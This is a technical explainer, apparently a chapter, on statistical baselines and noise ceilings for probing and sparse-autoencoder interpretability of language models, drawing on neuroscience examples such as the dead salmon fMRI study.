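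When labels vary within a group, the researcher should shuffle them within that group instead. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by distinguishing early activations from late ones. To control for this, the researchers shuffled labels only among activations at the same position. All 50 probes still beat this null. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, the average margin was 0.284 for the Llama model and 0.263 for the Qwen model.

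### The dead salmon

A threshold of 0.05 allows, on average, one false alarm in 20 tests when there is no real effect, and a brain scan can involve a separate test for each of thousands of voxels. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) showed that false alarms appear when researchers don't correct for the number of tests. They put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They then compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest, using a threshold of 0.001, as many published studies did.

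Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed, including a cluster inside the fish's brain cavity. Noise alone would produce about eight on average. False positives tend to occur side by side, because neighbouring voxels share noise and the standard software smooths the image, so requiring several adjacent voxels to pass, as many researchers did, offered little protection. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no voxel passed, even at a very lenient threshold of 0.25.

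The corrections were already available in all the major software packages. In the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues reported that 193 of 260 relevant studies in the 2008 volume of *NeuroImage* used them, but only 9 of 42 presenters at one conference poster session did. The salmon study later won an Ig Nobel Prize, and a post in Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* column credits it with changing how researchers think about corrections.

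The same arithmetic applies to a network. Suppose a researcher summarises the activations at each of 12 layers with 50 components and tests whether each component correlates with a label, for a total of 600 tests. At a threshold of 0.05, about 30 will pass even if no component is related to the label, and the probability of at least one false positive is practically 1.

Two corrections for this are common. The first limits the probability of getting even one false positive among the tests. Its simplest form, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, here giving 0.05/600, or about 0.00008. The second limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. It is more lenient and suits a search in which a few errors are tolerable.

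Bonferroni correction works badly with permutation tests. With 999 shuffles the smallest possible $p$ is 0.001, so no test could meet a threshold of 0.00008, which would take 11,999 shuffles to reach. The correction is also too strict when tests are correlated, as they are for neighbouring voxels and neighbouring layers. A better method is to run every test on each shuffle, keep only the highest score, and compare each real score with these highest scores. *Widespread aberrant functional connectivity throughout the whole brain in obstructive sleep apnea* tried ten versions of a classifier and kept the best score from each of 10,000 shuffles. With this method, 999 shuffles would be enough for a truth probe fitted at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

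### Randomized networks as a stronger null

These tests are easy to apply to language models, but passing them means much less there. One reason is that with enough data, even a tiny effect is statistically significant. Gwilliams, King and colleagues (2022), in *Neural dynamics of phoneme sequences reveal position-invariant code for content and order*, recorded the magnetic fields of 21 people's brains while each heard 50,518 speech sounds. Their decoders identified features of the sounds with an average accuracy of only 51–52%, against 50% for guessing, yet every result had a $p$ below 0.0001. An effect this small can still be interesting in a brain, because a noisy sensor may pick up only a trace of a strong signal. Activations have no recording noise, so a linear probe that reaches 51% has found very little, even though anything above about 50.1% would be significant with a million independent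 test items.

A second problem is that the shuffled-label null is too easy to reject. The null hypothesis is that the activations are unrelated to the labels. But even an untrained network computes its activations from the text, so they will be related to almost any label that can be predicted from the words.

A network with random weights that processes film reviews still gives each word its own vector, which is the same every time the word appears. Averaging the activations over a review gives roughly a sum of these vectors, blurred by the random layers. A linear probe trained on labelled reviews can find a direction along which "wonderful" pushes the sum up and "boring" pushes it down. The probe learns from the labels which words are positive, so the network only has to give different words different vectors.

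*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates this with BERT, a language model from 2018. The researchers randomized all its weights, averaged its activations over each of 300 sentences from film reviews, and tested many components at every layer for a correlation with positive or negative sentiment. Some correlations were significant at the 0.05 level. This repeats the salmon result, and a correction for multiple tests would probably have removed these correlations. A probe trained on all of a layer's activations also predicted sentiment better than chance.

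Their proposed test uses the same formula for $p$, but it randomizes the network's weights $B$ times instead of shuffling the labels. It repeats the analysis on each randomized network, and $b$ is the number of those networks that match or beat the trained one. With 100 randomized networks, the smallest possible $p$ is 1/101, or about 0.01. The researchers tried the test on three probes.

The first predicted the sentiment of 1,000 film review sentences from the trained BERT. Every layer did much better than guessing, but none was significantly better than the randomized networks at a threshold of 0.05, meaning that for each layer at least five of the 100 randomized networks did as well. BERT may still compute something about sentiment. Individual words reveal the sentiment of most reviews, which leaves a trained network little room to do better, and the gap between the trained and randomized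 networks did widen in the later layers.

The second probe predicted word classes, such as noun or verb. The middle layers still scored significantly higher than the randomized networks, but by a much smaller margin than over a simple baseline. The other layers did not score significantly higher than the randomized networks, again because the class can largely be predicted from the word itself.

The third predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small model, Pythia-160m. This time the researchers kept the trained word vectors and randomized only the layers. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers lowered this to about 38% by the end of the network. The trained layers did somewhat better than the random ones, and in the last few layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations. So the result passed this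 test, but much of the geographic information a probe could read was already in the word vectors.

### Random labels for each word

A probe can also score well by memorising. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a null for this that is still in regular use. They studied probes that predict the word class of each word from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the null, which they call a control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same 45 classes. If "dog" got the tag for adverbs, it kept that tag in every sentence. A probe can learn such tags only by memorising them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

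| Probe | Real word classes (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the large nonlinear probe does nearly as well on random labels, so its 97.3% could come largely from memorising a label for each word. Selectivity can also change a conclusion about the model. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer simply because words are easier to recognise there.

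The null measures memorisation because each word keeps its tag and the test sentences contain many of the same words as the training sentences, so a probe that memorises the tags can score above chance. With ordinary shuffled labels, memorising doesn't help on new items, and even the most powerful probe falls to chance. Later work often blurs this distinction. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a control task as any assignment of random labels to inputs, and *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) built its control task by shuffling the targets ten times and averaging the scores. On held-out items, subtracting such a score amounts to subtracting chance, which doesn't show how much the probe memorised.

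*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a more basic objection. It tests a probe that works by prompting the language model, which scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points less than on real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, this was the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other experiments had suggested it was the most selective. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on a control task. To look up a word's random tag, a probe must first identify the word from the activation. Hewitt and Liang's figures support this, since the same linear probe scored 71.2% on random tags at ELMo's first layer and about 65% at its second. Selectivity is therefore safer for comparing probes on one layer than for comparing layers.

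The equivalent for the truth probe would be to give each country a random label, so that every statement ending in "France" counts as true and every statement ending in "Peru" as false. A probe with 4,096 weights would probably learn this easily. But memorised labels don't help if the test statements are about countries absent from the training set, so splitting the data by country already rules out most of the memorisation this null is meant to detect.

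### Sparse autoencoders on randomized networks

Some of the most debated results concern sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to find out what activations contain without choosing a label first. A sparse autoencoder approximates each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions, called latents, from a very large set. Researchers hope that each latent stands for a single concept. To check, they have one language model describe a latent from the texts on which it is most active. A second model then uses the description to predict where else the latent will be active. The accuracy of these predictions is the latent's interpretability score.

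In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this procedure on trained and randomized versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained each autoencoder on 100 million tokens, with 32 active latents per activation, and scored a random sample of 100 latents. In many settings, particularly in the larger models, the scores for randomized networks were close to those for trained ones. Scores fell to about chance only when the researchers gave a trained model a new random vector for each occurrence of a token, instead of the same vector every time.

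This control suggests that randomized networks score well because they keep words distinct, which lets an autoencoder find latents that each respond to one word, such as "trainers", "papers" or "small". Such latents get excellent scores, since a description like "active on the word *papers*" is easy to write and check. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, whereas in randomized ones the latents remained tied to one or a few tokens. Only the trained models had latents that responded to many different words and still matched their descriptions.

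Other researchers gave much the same explanation in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. Several thought the scoring was flawed but saw no reason to give up on sparse autoencoders. One pointed out that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues had already tried a one-layer model with random weights in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). They too found many single-word latents, and could make little sense of the rest. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the text alone does. Heap and colleagues agree that autoencoders may capture more in trained networks, but argue that an average interpretability score does not establish this.

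For their null, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. In their main comparison, the partly randomized autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a concept with a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts by changing latents.

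These figures overstate how little the training of an autoencoder matters. In the version that came closest overall, the directions started random but could each move up to about 37 degrees from their starting point. That is a lot of freedom in a space with thousands of dimensions, since a direction that began unrelated to a concept could still reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. With fixed random directions, the score for editing facts dropped to between 0.57 and 0.62, and in one comparison the share of variation reproduced fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Even then, concept detection hardly suffered. The autoencoders had 73,728 latents, and a search through that many will find some that happen to correlate with almost any concept.

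### Choosing a null

Each null destroys one thing and leaves the rest intact, so the right choice depends on the claim.

| Null | What stays intact | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The activations and the mix of labels | Are the activations related to the labels at all? |
| Random label for each word | The activations, and a rule that a probe can memorise | Could the probe have memorised words? |
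| Randomized weights throughout | The architecture and the input | Does the result depend on training? |
| Randomized layers, trained word vectors | What the model learned about single words | Do the layers add anything to the word vectors? |
| Random rotation of the activations | All distances and angles between activations | Do individual neurons matter? |
| Early checkpoint | The architecture and what the model learned first | Did the result appear only later in training? |

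Decoders that generate text need one more null, in which noise replaces the recording or activation.

A random rotation can't test the truth probe. If every activation is rotated, rotating the probe's weights in the same way gives exactly the same answers, so a refitted probe recovers the original score. Rotation is useful for testing claims about single neurons, because it mixes each neuron's value with all the others. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* uses such a baseline and reports that almost all of an autoencoder's features were tied to individual neurons more closely than expected under a random rotation.

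One objection to randomized networks is that they are too easy to beat. A network that had learned only which words have similar meanings would beat a random one at many tasks without performing the computation claimed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls this a low bar. The method of randomizing also matters. Heap and colleagues drew new weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and the resulting networks resembled the trained model more closely than Pythia with its actual starting weights did. The starting weights may differ from the trained ones in overall scale, so a researcher who used only the starting weights could mistake an effect of scale for an effect of learning.

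The second objection to using untrained networks as a baseline is that they are too hard to beat. A random network preserves much of its input, so a probe can learn to compute the property itself. A trained network may compute sentiment and still score no higher than a random one, because a probe can predict sentiment well by counting positive and negative words.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that the comparison should measure what training adds, and that failing it does not imply that the information is absent. When the words already give most of the answer, researchers can switch to a task whose labels a linear probe cannot read from the words alone. If randomized networks are too easy to beat, researchers can add stricter nulls, such as partly trained checkpoints, and report which ones they used. The test takes little compute, because twenty randomized networks are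 enough to make a $p$ below 0.05 possible and none of them has to be trained.

Classifying statements about cities as true or false is a good task for this comparison. A randomized Llama has no information linking Paris to France, so its probe should score close to 0.5 if the test countries are new to the probe and equally common in true and false statements. A trained model's near-perfect score would then be due almost entirely to training. The probe could still be detecting familiar word pairings instead of truth, so a checkpoint that has learned common pairings but answers geography questions badly would be a much stricter baseline.

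## Estimating the highest score that was possible

Besides the score expected without any effect, neuroscientists estimate the score that a perfect model would reach on the same recordings, called the noise ceiling. It is often far below 1, because part of every recording is noise that no model can predict. If a model's predictions for a voxel have a correlation of 0.40 with the recorded responses, the model may have missed most of what drives the voxel, or it may have captured nearly everything except the noise. Researchers need an estimate of the noise ceiling to tell these cases apart.

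### Splitting the repeats in half

The usual estimate requires an experiment that presents each stimulus several times. Suppose that a voxel's response is the sum of a signal, which depends only on the stimulus and has variance $\sigma_s^2$ across stimuli, and noise, which has variance $\sigma^2$ and is independent on every presentation. Averaging $n$ presentations reduces the noise variance to $\sigma^2/n$. A perfect model predicts the signal exactly, so the share of the variance in the averaged responses that it explains is

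$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma^2/n}.$$

This share is the reliability of the averaged responses. Nobody can observe the signal directly, but the agreement between repeats reveals how large it is. The researcher divides the presentations of each stimulus at random into two halves, averages each half, and correlates the two sets of averages across stimuli. Each half contains only $n/2$ presentations and therefore has twice the noise variance of the full average, so the expected correlation is

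$$r = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + 2\sigma^2/n}.$$

Solving this for the noise and substituting the result into the first formula gives

$$\rho = \frac{2r}{1+r}.$$

Charles Spearman and William Brown published this correction in 1910 for psychological tests, where the "repeats" are the test questions. The square of a correlation is the share of variance explained, so the highest correlation any model can reach is $\sqrt{\rho}$.

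If the halves correlate at $r = 0.25$, the reliability is 0.5/1.25, or 0.40, and the ceiling for a correlation is 0.63. A model with a correlation of 0.40 explains 0.16 of the total variance. Since only 0.40 of the variance can be explained, the model captures 40% of the explainable variance.

Someone who forgot the square root would take 0.40 as the ceiling and, because the model's correlation is also 0.40, wrongly conclude that the model is perfect. Van Bree, Styrnal and Hebart (2025) warn against this error in *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?* and suggest, based on a systematic review of the literature, that it is the most common way of reading a split-half ceiling.

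A noise ceiling describes a dataset, not a brain region, because it rises with the number of repeats. If the ceiling of 0.63 came from ten presentations per stimulus, a hundred presentations would raise it to 0.93. The estimate also needs plenty of data. *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026), a blog post that gives the full derivation, warns that the formula can be unreliable when the halves are only weakly correlated. The author's laboratory typically used it with hundreds of images and about 50 repeats of each.

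### Predicting one person from others

Many language experiments have no repeats, because a story is no longer new the second time someone reads or hears it. Researchers then use other people's scans in place of repeats. Merlin and Toneva (2022), in *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction*, analysed scans of eight people who each read a chapter of *Harry Potter* word by word. To estimate the ceiling for one person's voxels, they fitted linear models that predict that person's scans from another person's. If the other person's scans hardly predict a voxel, the voxel probably contains little signal that depends on the text. In some comparisons, they kept only voxels with an estimated ceiling above 0.05. Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, used the same threshold to choose voxels for training.

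The method assumes that whatever is predictable in one person's response is also present in the other people's recordings. If it is not, the estimated ceiling is too low, which makes models look better than they are. A fuller version varies the number of other people used for the prediction and extrapolates to an infinite number.

### How accurate the estimates are

Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, compared five common estimators. They derived formulas for how four of them behave, analysed the fifth geometrically, and tested the results on simulated recordings, whose true ceiling they knew. They also looked for the same patterns in three real datasets:

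- fMRI from one person who saw 100 images 12 times each
- EEG from one person who saw 200 images 80 times each
- fMRI from 16 people who each watched a 48-minute episode of *Sherlock* once

The table shows the direction of each estimator's error, ignoring random error from having few stimuli. Split-half and across-trial variance estimate the ceiling for averaged responses, and the other three estimate it for single recordings.

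| Estimator | How it works | Same person, same conditions | Different people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-half | Correlates two halves of the repeats and applies the correction | Accurate if every repeat is equally noisy | Too low, by an amount proportional to 1/n |
| Across-trial variance | Measures the noise from the spread across repeats and subtracts it | Accurate | Too low, by an amount proportional to 1/n |
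| Leave-one-out correlation | Correlates one recording with the average of the others | Too low, but improves with more repeats | Too low, however many people take part |
| Trial-to-mean correlation | Does the same, but includes the recording itself in the average | Usually too high, but improves with more repeats | Too low once there are enough people |
| Leave-one-out prediction | Predicts one recording from all the others by regression | Not tested, because there were too few images | Too low in the simulations |

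Ceiling estimates based on different people's responses are too low because people express the same signal differently. A voxel may respond strongly to faces and weakly to speech in one person, while the voxel at the same position in someone else does the reverse. Averaging over people blurs these differences. Regression can in principle correct for them by recombining other people's voxels to match the target, but in practice there are too many voxels and too few time points to fit it well. The usual extrapolation also assumes that the estimate levels off quickly as people are added. Maier and colleagues suggest that these problems may explain why published model scores so often exceed the estimated ceiling.

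The estimates can also be too high. This tends to happen to split-half and across-trial estimates when signals are weak and stimuli are few, because researchers set negative values to zero but keep the values that are too high by chance. Noise that several repeats share, such as slow scanner drift, also raises every estimate because it looks like signal.

The real datasets could confirm only the general pattern, because their true ceilings are unknown. When only a lower bound on the ceiling is available, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting a range. A score of 0.30 with an estimated ceiling of at least 0.50 would be reported as "between 0.30 and 0.60 of what was possible".

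### Averaging repeats to improve a decoder

Noise also limits decoders, but it is in their input rather than in what they predict. A simple way to measure its effect is to average the input over repeats and see how much accuracy rises. In Kay and colleagues' experiment, for example, photographs were much easier to identify from responses averaged over 13 presentations than from a single presentation.

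D'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025), in *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, did this on a much larger scale. Their data came from 723 people who read or heard a total of five million words during EEG or magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields. For each word, the decoder ranked 250 candidates. With a single recording, the right word was in the top ten up to 37% of the time, compared with 4% for guessing. When the researchers averaged the decoder's predictions over eight occurrences of the same word, it was in the top ten nearly 80% of the time in one dataset. Averaging roughly doubled accuracy in most of the datasets.

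They conclude that noise is a major constraint on their decoder. If the decoder had learned the wrong relation between recordings and words, averaging would have helped much less. But some of the gain came from cancelling responses to the surrounding words, rather than recording noise, because the occurrences of a word came from different sentences. This may partly explain why averaging over contexts within one person helped considerably more than averaging over people who had met the word in the same context. Averaging is also of little use for communicating through a decoder, because the person would have to produce each word eight times.

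### Why the noise ceiling is uninformative for activations

None of this carries over directly to language models. Running the same text through a model twice gives the same activation, so the two halves of any set of repeats correlate perfectly. With $r = 1$, the formula gives a ceiling of 1 for every layer and every model, even for a probe trained on random labels.

A model's activations for the same text can differ slightly between runs, because computers that serve language models process several texts together in a batch, and the batch size affects how the hardware rounds its sums. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured this effect in three models. In 32-bit arithmetic, changing the batch size left at least 99.9% of the activations at the end of the prompt exactly the same in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, it typically changed the activations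 by about 1% of their length in those two models and by half as much in Gemma-3-4B.

A 1% difference between two runs barely lowers the highest possible score. Even if only a tenth of an activation's squared length varied from text to text, the correlation between the runs would be about 0.9995. Changing the batch size or number format altered only 0.076% of the classifications by Khatri's probes at the end of the prompt, which confirms that the noise is negligible.

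This holds only as long as the text stays the same. When the models generated the continuation, rounding sometimes changed which of two nearly equally likely tokens was chosen, and everything after that token could differ. In bfloat16, changing the batch size made the two runs diverge by the twentieth token in 25% of cases. Where the texts had diverged, 12.9% of the probes' classifications changed, compared with 0.12–0.15% where they still matched. Researchers can therefore get more repeatable activations for generated text by saving the text and running it through the model again instead of regenerating it.

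A language model's activations are recorded exactly, so recording noise can't explain a low score on them. Any noise is in the target, which may be a human judgement, a sample of the model's behaviour, or the result of another training run. In a typical brain decoding experiment, the noise is in the recording, and the experimenter knows exactly which picture was on the screen.

### Disagreement about the labels

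People agree on which country a city is in, so the highest possible score on the city statements is close to 1. Whether a reply is helpful, evasive or sycophantic is a matter of judgement, so labellers may disagree, and a probe cannot consistently match labels on which they do.

The ceiling is higher than the agreement between labellers. Both labellers make errors, but a perfect probe would make none, so it would agree with either labeller more often than they agree with each other. Using the agreement between labellers as the ceiling is the same mistake as leaving out the square root in brain studies.

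*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) is one of the probing papers that compare their scores with an estimate of the highest possible score. Its probes predicted which of two chatbot replies people preferred. On one dataset they reached only 60–62%, which the paper suggests is close to the limit because annotators agree with each other only about 63% of the time.

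But that level of agreement is compatible with very different ceilings. If a share $p$ of all possible annotators prefers the more popular reply, two annotators agree on that pair with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. If every pair of replies is equally hard, 63% agreement implies that $p$ is about 0.755, so a perfect probe would match 75.5% of the labels. If annotators are instead unanimous on 26% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest, they also agree 63% of the time, but a perfect probe would match only 63% of the labels. The probes may therefore have captured most of the possible improvement over guessing, or less than half of it. Several labels for each pair would distinguish these cases by showing whether the disagreement is concentrated on certain pairs.

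With graded labels, researchers can use the same correction as for brains. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and an automatic judge graded the same model outputs. Each person's grades correlated at 0.587 to 0.657 with the mean of the other three, which the paper treats as the human ceiling. The judge's grades correlated at 0.698 with the mean of all four. If the four people made independent errors of similar size, the reliability of their mean would be about 0.81, and a perfect judge could reach a correlation of about 0.90. A fifth person would still be no more reliable than the judge, as the paper concludes, but the judge has more room to improve than the comparison with the human ceiling suggests.

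When each item has only one label, researchers can recheck a sample. *TamilEOT* (2026), a study of speech recordings outside the field of interpretability, rechecked the labels of 197 clips. The labels were right 99.3% of the time where the two sources behind each label agreed, and 93.5% of the time where they disagreed. Weighting the two cases by how common they were gives an overall label accuracy of 97.1%. The best model scored 86.13%, so label errors were not what limited its score. A score well above 97.1% would have suggested that the model had learned the labellers' mistakes. Three of the 197 labels from the recheck also turned out to be wrong.

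Agreement between graders can vary widely within a single study. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) had two people grade explanations of how parts of a network work. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), was 0.8 for the quality of the descriptions but only 0.46 for whether a proposed experiment fully tested a hypothesis. The paper used the lower of the two grades when they differed, which makes the standard stricter but does not make the grades more consistent.

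All these estimates assume that labellers err independently. Two language models trained on similar text may share their errors, and a ceiling estimated from their agreement would then be too high, as happens with shared noise in brain recordings. If models supply the labels, people should recheck a sample.

### Targets that vary from sample to sample

Language models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. This matters for a probe that reads the end of the question and predicts how often the model will answer correctly. The activation is fixed, but the researcher can only estimate the target by sampling some number of answers, $M$. If $p$ is the true rate of correct answers for a question, the highest possible share of explained variance is

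$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\mathrm{Var}(p) + \mathrm{E}[p(1-p)]/M},$$

where the variance and the average E are taken over questions. Suppose the true rates average 50% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With one answer per question, a perfect probe explains 16% of the variance. With ten answers it explains 66%, and with a hundred it explains 95%. A researcher who sampled one answer and obtained 0.15 would have an almost perfect probe.

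The true rates are unknown, but the split-half method works here unchanged. The researcher divides the sampled answers to each question into two halves, correlates the two estimated rates across questions, and applies $2r/(1+r)$. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) estimated a ceiling this way for probes that predict how often a model gives a particular kind of response, and compared that ceiling with the variance the probes explained. Sampling is much cheaper than scanning people, so a researcher can usually raise a low ceiling by drawing more answers.

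This ceiling applies only to predictions about what a model would do on other runs. It does not apply to Bhandari and colleagues' probes, which judged each answer after the model had written it, when sampling could no longer change it. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) makes the same distinction between properties of the current run and properties of future runs. It forecasts properties of future runs, such as how consistent a model's answers will be if it is run again. Its training labels come from resampling, so scores on them have a sampling ceiling.

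### Differences between training runs

Some readings depend on random choices made while training the decoder. A sparse autoencoder starts from random weights, set by a number called the seed, and changing the seed may change the latents. Researchers who want to claim that the latents are the model's own units need to know how many reappear when the autoencoder is trained with a different seed.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in the random seed. They matched each latent in one with a latent in the other to maximize the overall similarity. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner when matched by encoder weights and by decoder weights, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. By this standard, the two autoencoders shared 42% of about 33,000 latents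 on Pythia 160M and 30% of about 131,000 on Llama 3 8B. Even with nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. Some unshared latents had excellent descriptions, so a good description doesn't guarantee that a latent will reappear with a different seed.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The higher agreement does not contradict the Llama results, because GPT-2 is a smaller model, the autoencoders had fewer latents, and the matching rule compared only one set of weights. Paulo and Belrose had also found more overlap between smaller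 autoencoders.

Removing the unstable latents barely affected how well the autoencoder reproduced the activations, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. As a group, the unstable latents also covered much the same directions in every run. The autoencoders seem to have found the same region of the space but divided it up differently. If so, a researcher can make claims about the region but not about the individual latents.

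Gerasimov and colleagues also repeated the analysis on a GPT-2 with random weights, and the share of stable latents fell sharply. The descriptions could still score well on the random network, as they had in Heap and colleagues' experiments, so measuring stability revealed a problem that the interpretability scores did not.

When one set of latents serves as the standard for another, agreement between seeds works as a ceiling. If two runs on the same model share only 40% of their latents, a 40% match between latents from two different models is as high as could be expected. The threshold for a match affects both figures, so it must be the same for both. Latents with similar weights can still have different effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), which studied an image network, recommends reporting how many matched pairs also change the output in the same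 way when removed.

Low agreement between seeds does not limit a probe's accuracy, because two decoders can divide the activations differently and still predict a label equally well. An ordinary linear probe with a penalty on large weights should come out almost the same whatever the seed, because the fitting problem has a single best solution. The choice of training statements matters more, so the corresponding check is to refit the probe on different samples of statements and compare the resulting directions.

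### Which ceiling to use

The right ceiling depends on what supplies the target.

| Target | What limits the score | How to estimate the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A checkable fact, such as the country a city is in | Errors in the labels | Recheck a random sample |
| A judgement by people or models | Disagreement between labellers | Collect several independent labels per item |
| How often the model does something | The number of samples | Split the samples in half and correct |
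| Latents from another training run | The random seed | Train again with different seeds on the same activations |

Even labels without errors can be unpredictable if the input does not determine them. This sets a separate limit on the score, which *How High Is 0.6?* estimates from the full input.

Several sources of noise can also limit the score at once. If people judge whether a model's sampled replies are sycophantic, the measured rate for each prompt depends on which replies were sampled and who judged them. If the same person judges both halves of the replies, that person's habits will be counted as signal. The two halves should therefore contain different replies judged by different people, so that their correlation reflects both sources of noise.

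## Measuring what the input text already reveals

A probe can beat chance on new items, and even approach its ceiling, simply because the answer was already in the text. Decoding from the retina has the same problem, since a decoder can name objects that the retina does not recognise. Kriegeskorte and Douglas illustrate this with pictures of cats and dogs. One picture of a cat and one of a dog produce different patterns in the retina, so a linear decoder can tell them apart on fresh recordings. With many pictures of each animal, it will probably still succeed if the same pictures appear in training and testing, because it has enough weights to fit each picture individually. It fails only when the test pictures show new cats and dogs, because no linear boundary separates retinal responses to cats from responses to dogs.

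In vision, then, testing a linear decoder on new pictures solves much of the problem. The same approach works less well in language because a new text consists mostly of familiar words, which is why probes could predict the sentiment of new film reviews even from randomized networks. To find out what a model contributes, researchers have to measure how much of the score comes from the text alone.

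### Why the information is nearly always present

The retina problem has a general mathematical form, the data processing inequality. Suppose $Y$ is a label, $X$ a text and $h$ the activations that a model computes from the text. Then

$$I(Y;h) \le I(Y;X),$$

where $I(Y;X)$, the mutual information, is the average number of bits by which knowing $X$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$. In words, processing a text cannot add information about the label. The same holds from each layer to the next, provided that $h$ includes the activations of all the tokens. (A single token's activation can gain information, because each layer mixes in the vectors of earlier tokens.)

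The eye and the later stages of processing in the brain lose some detail, so information found at a late stage has at least been kept through the earlier ones. A language model loses almost none of the information in its input text. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with probability one, different texts produce different activations at their last tokens. The proof applies to standard models that start from random weights and take any finite number of training steps. The researchers also compared 100,000 texts, about five billion pairs, in several models and found no two with the same activation.

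They then recovered texts from the activations of all the tokens at one layer. Their algorithm tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the recorded activation, keeps that token, and moves on to the second. Tested on GPT-2 Small with 100 texts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token and took an average of 28 seconds per text. The last token's activation alone also determines the text in principle, but they left an efficient method for recovering the text from it to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes the problem as having a single correct answer that is difficult to compute.

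When the activations identify the text, the inequality becomes an equality. The activations of every layer then contain information about every property that the text determines, whether or not the network has been trained. So the first of the four claims a reading may support, that the information is present, is automatically true, and we learn nothing about the model from it.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, make the same point with an extreme example. If someone gave every sentence its own number, that number would have as much mutual information with any property of the sentence as a language model's activation does, yet it would be nearly useless. Mutual information ignores how much work the decoder still has to do. The researchers therefore measure usable information,

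$$I_{\mathcal V}(h \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid h),$$

where $\mathcal V$ is a chosen family of decoders, such as linear ones. $H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid h)$ is the lowest average value of $-\log p(\text{correct label})$ that any decoder in the family can reach from $h$, and $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ is the lowest value without any input. Processing can increase usable information, just as decrypting a document makes its topic readable without adding anything to it. This turns the question into a comparison between what a simple decoder can read from the activations and what it can read from the text.

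### How brain researchers control for confounds

Brain researchers make similar comparisons when they suspect a confound, a variable they are not interested in that is related to both the recordings and what they want to decode. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, tested two common remedies on anatomical scans of 217 people. Their decoder predicted whether each person was a man or a woman. Men have larger bodies and brains on average, so the decoder might use only brain size. Given only brain size, it scored 0.78 or 0.81, depending on the type of tissue used to estimate size, while guessing scores about 0.5. A score of 0.80 from the full scans would therefore not be evidence of any other anatomical difference.

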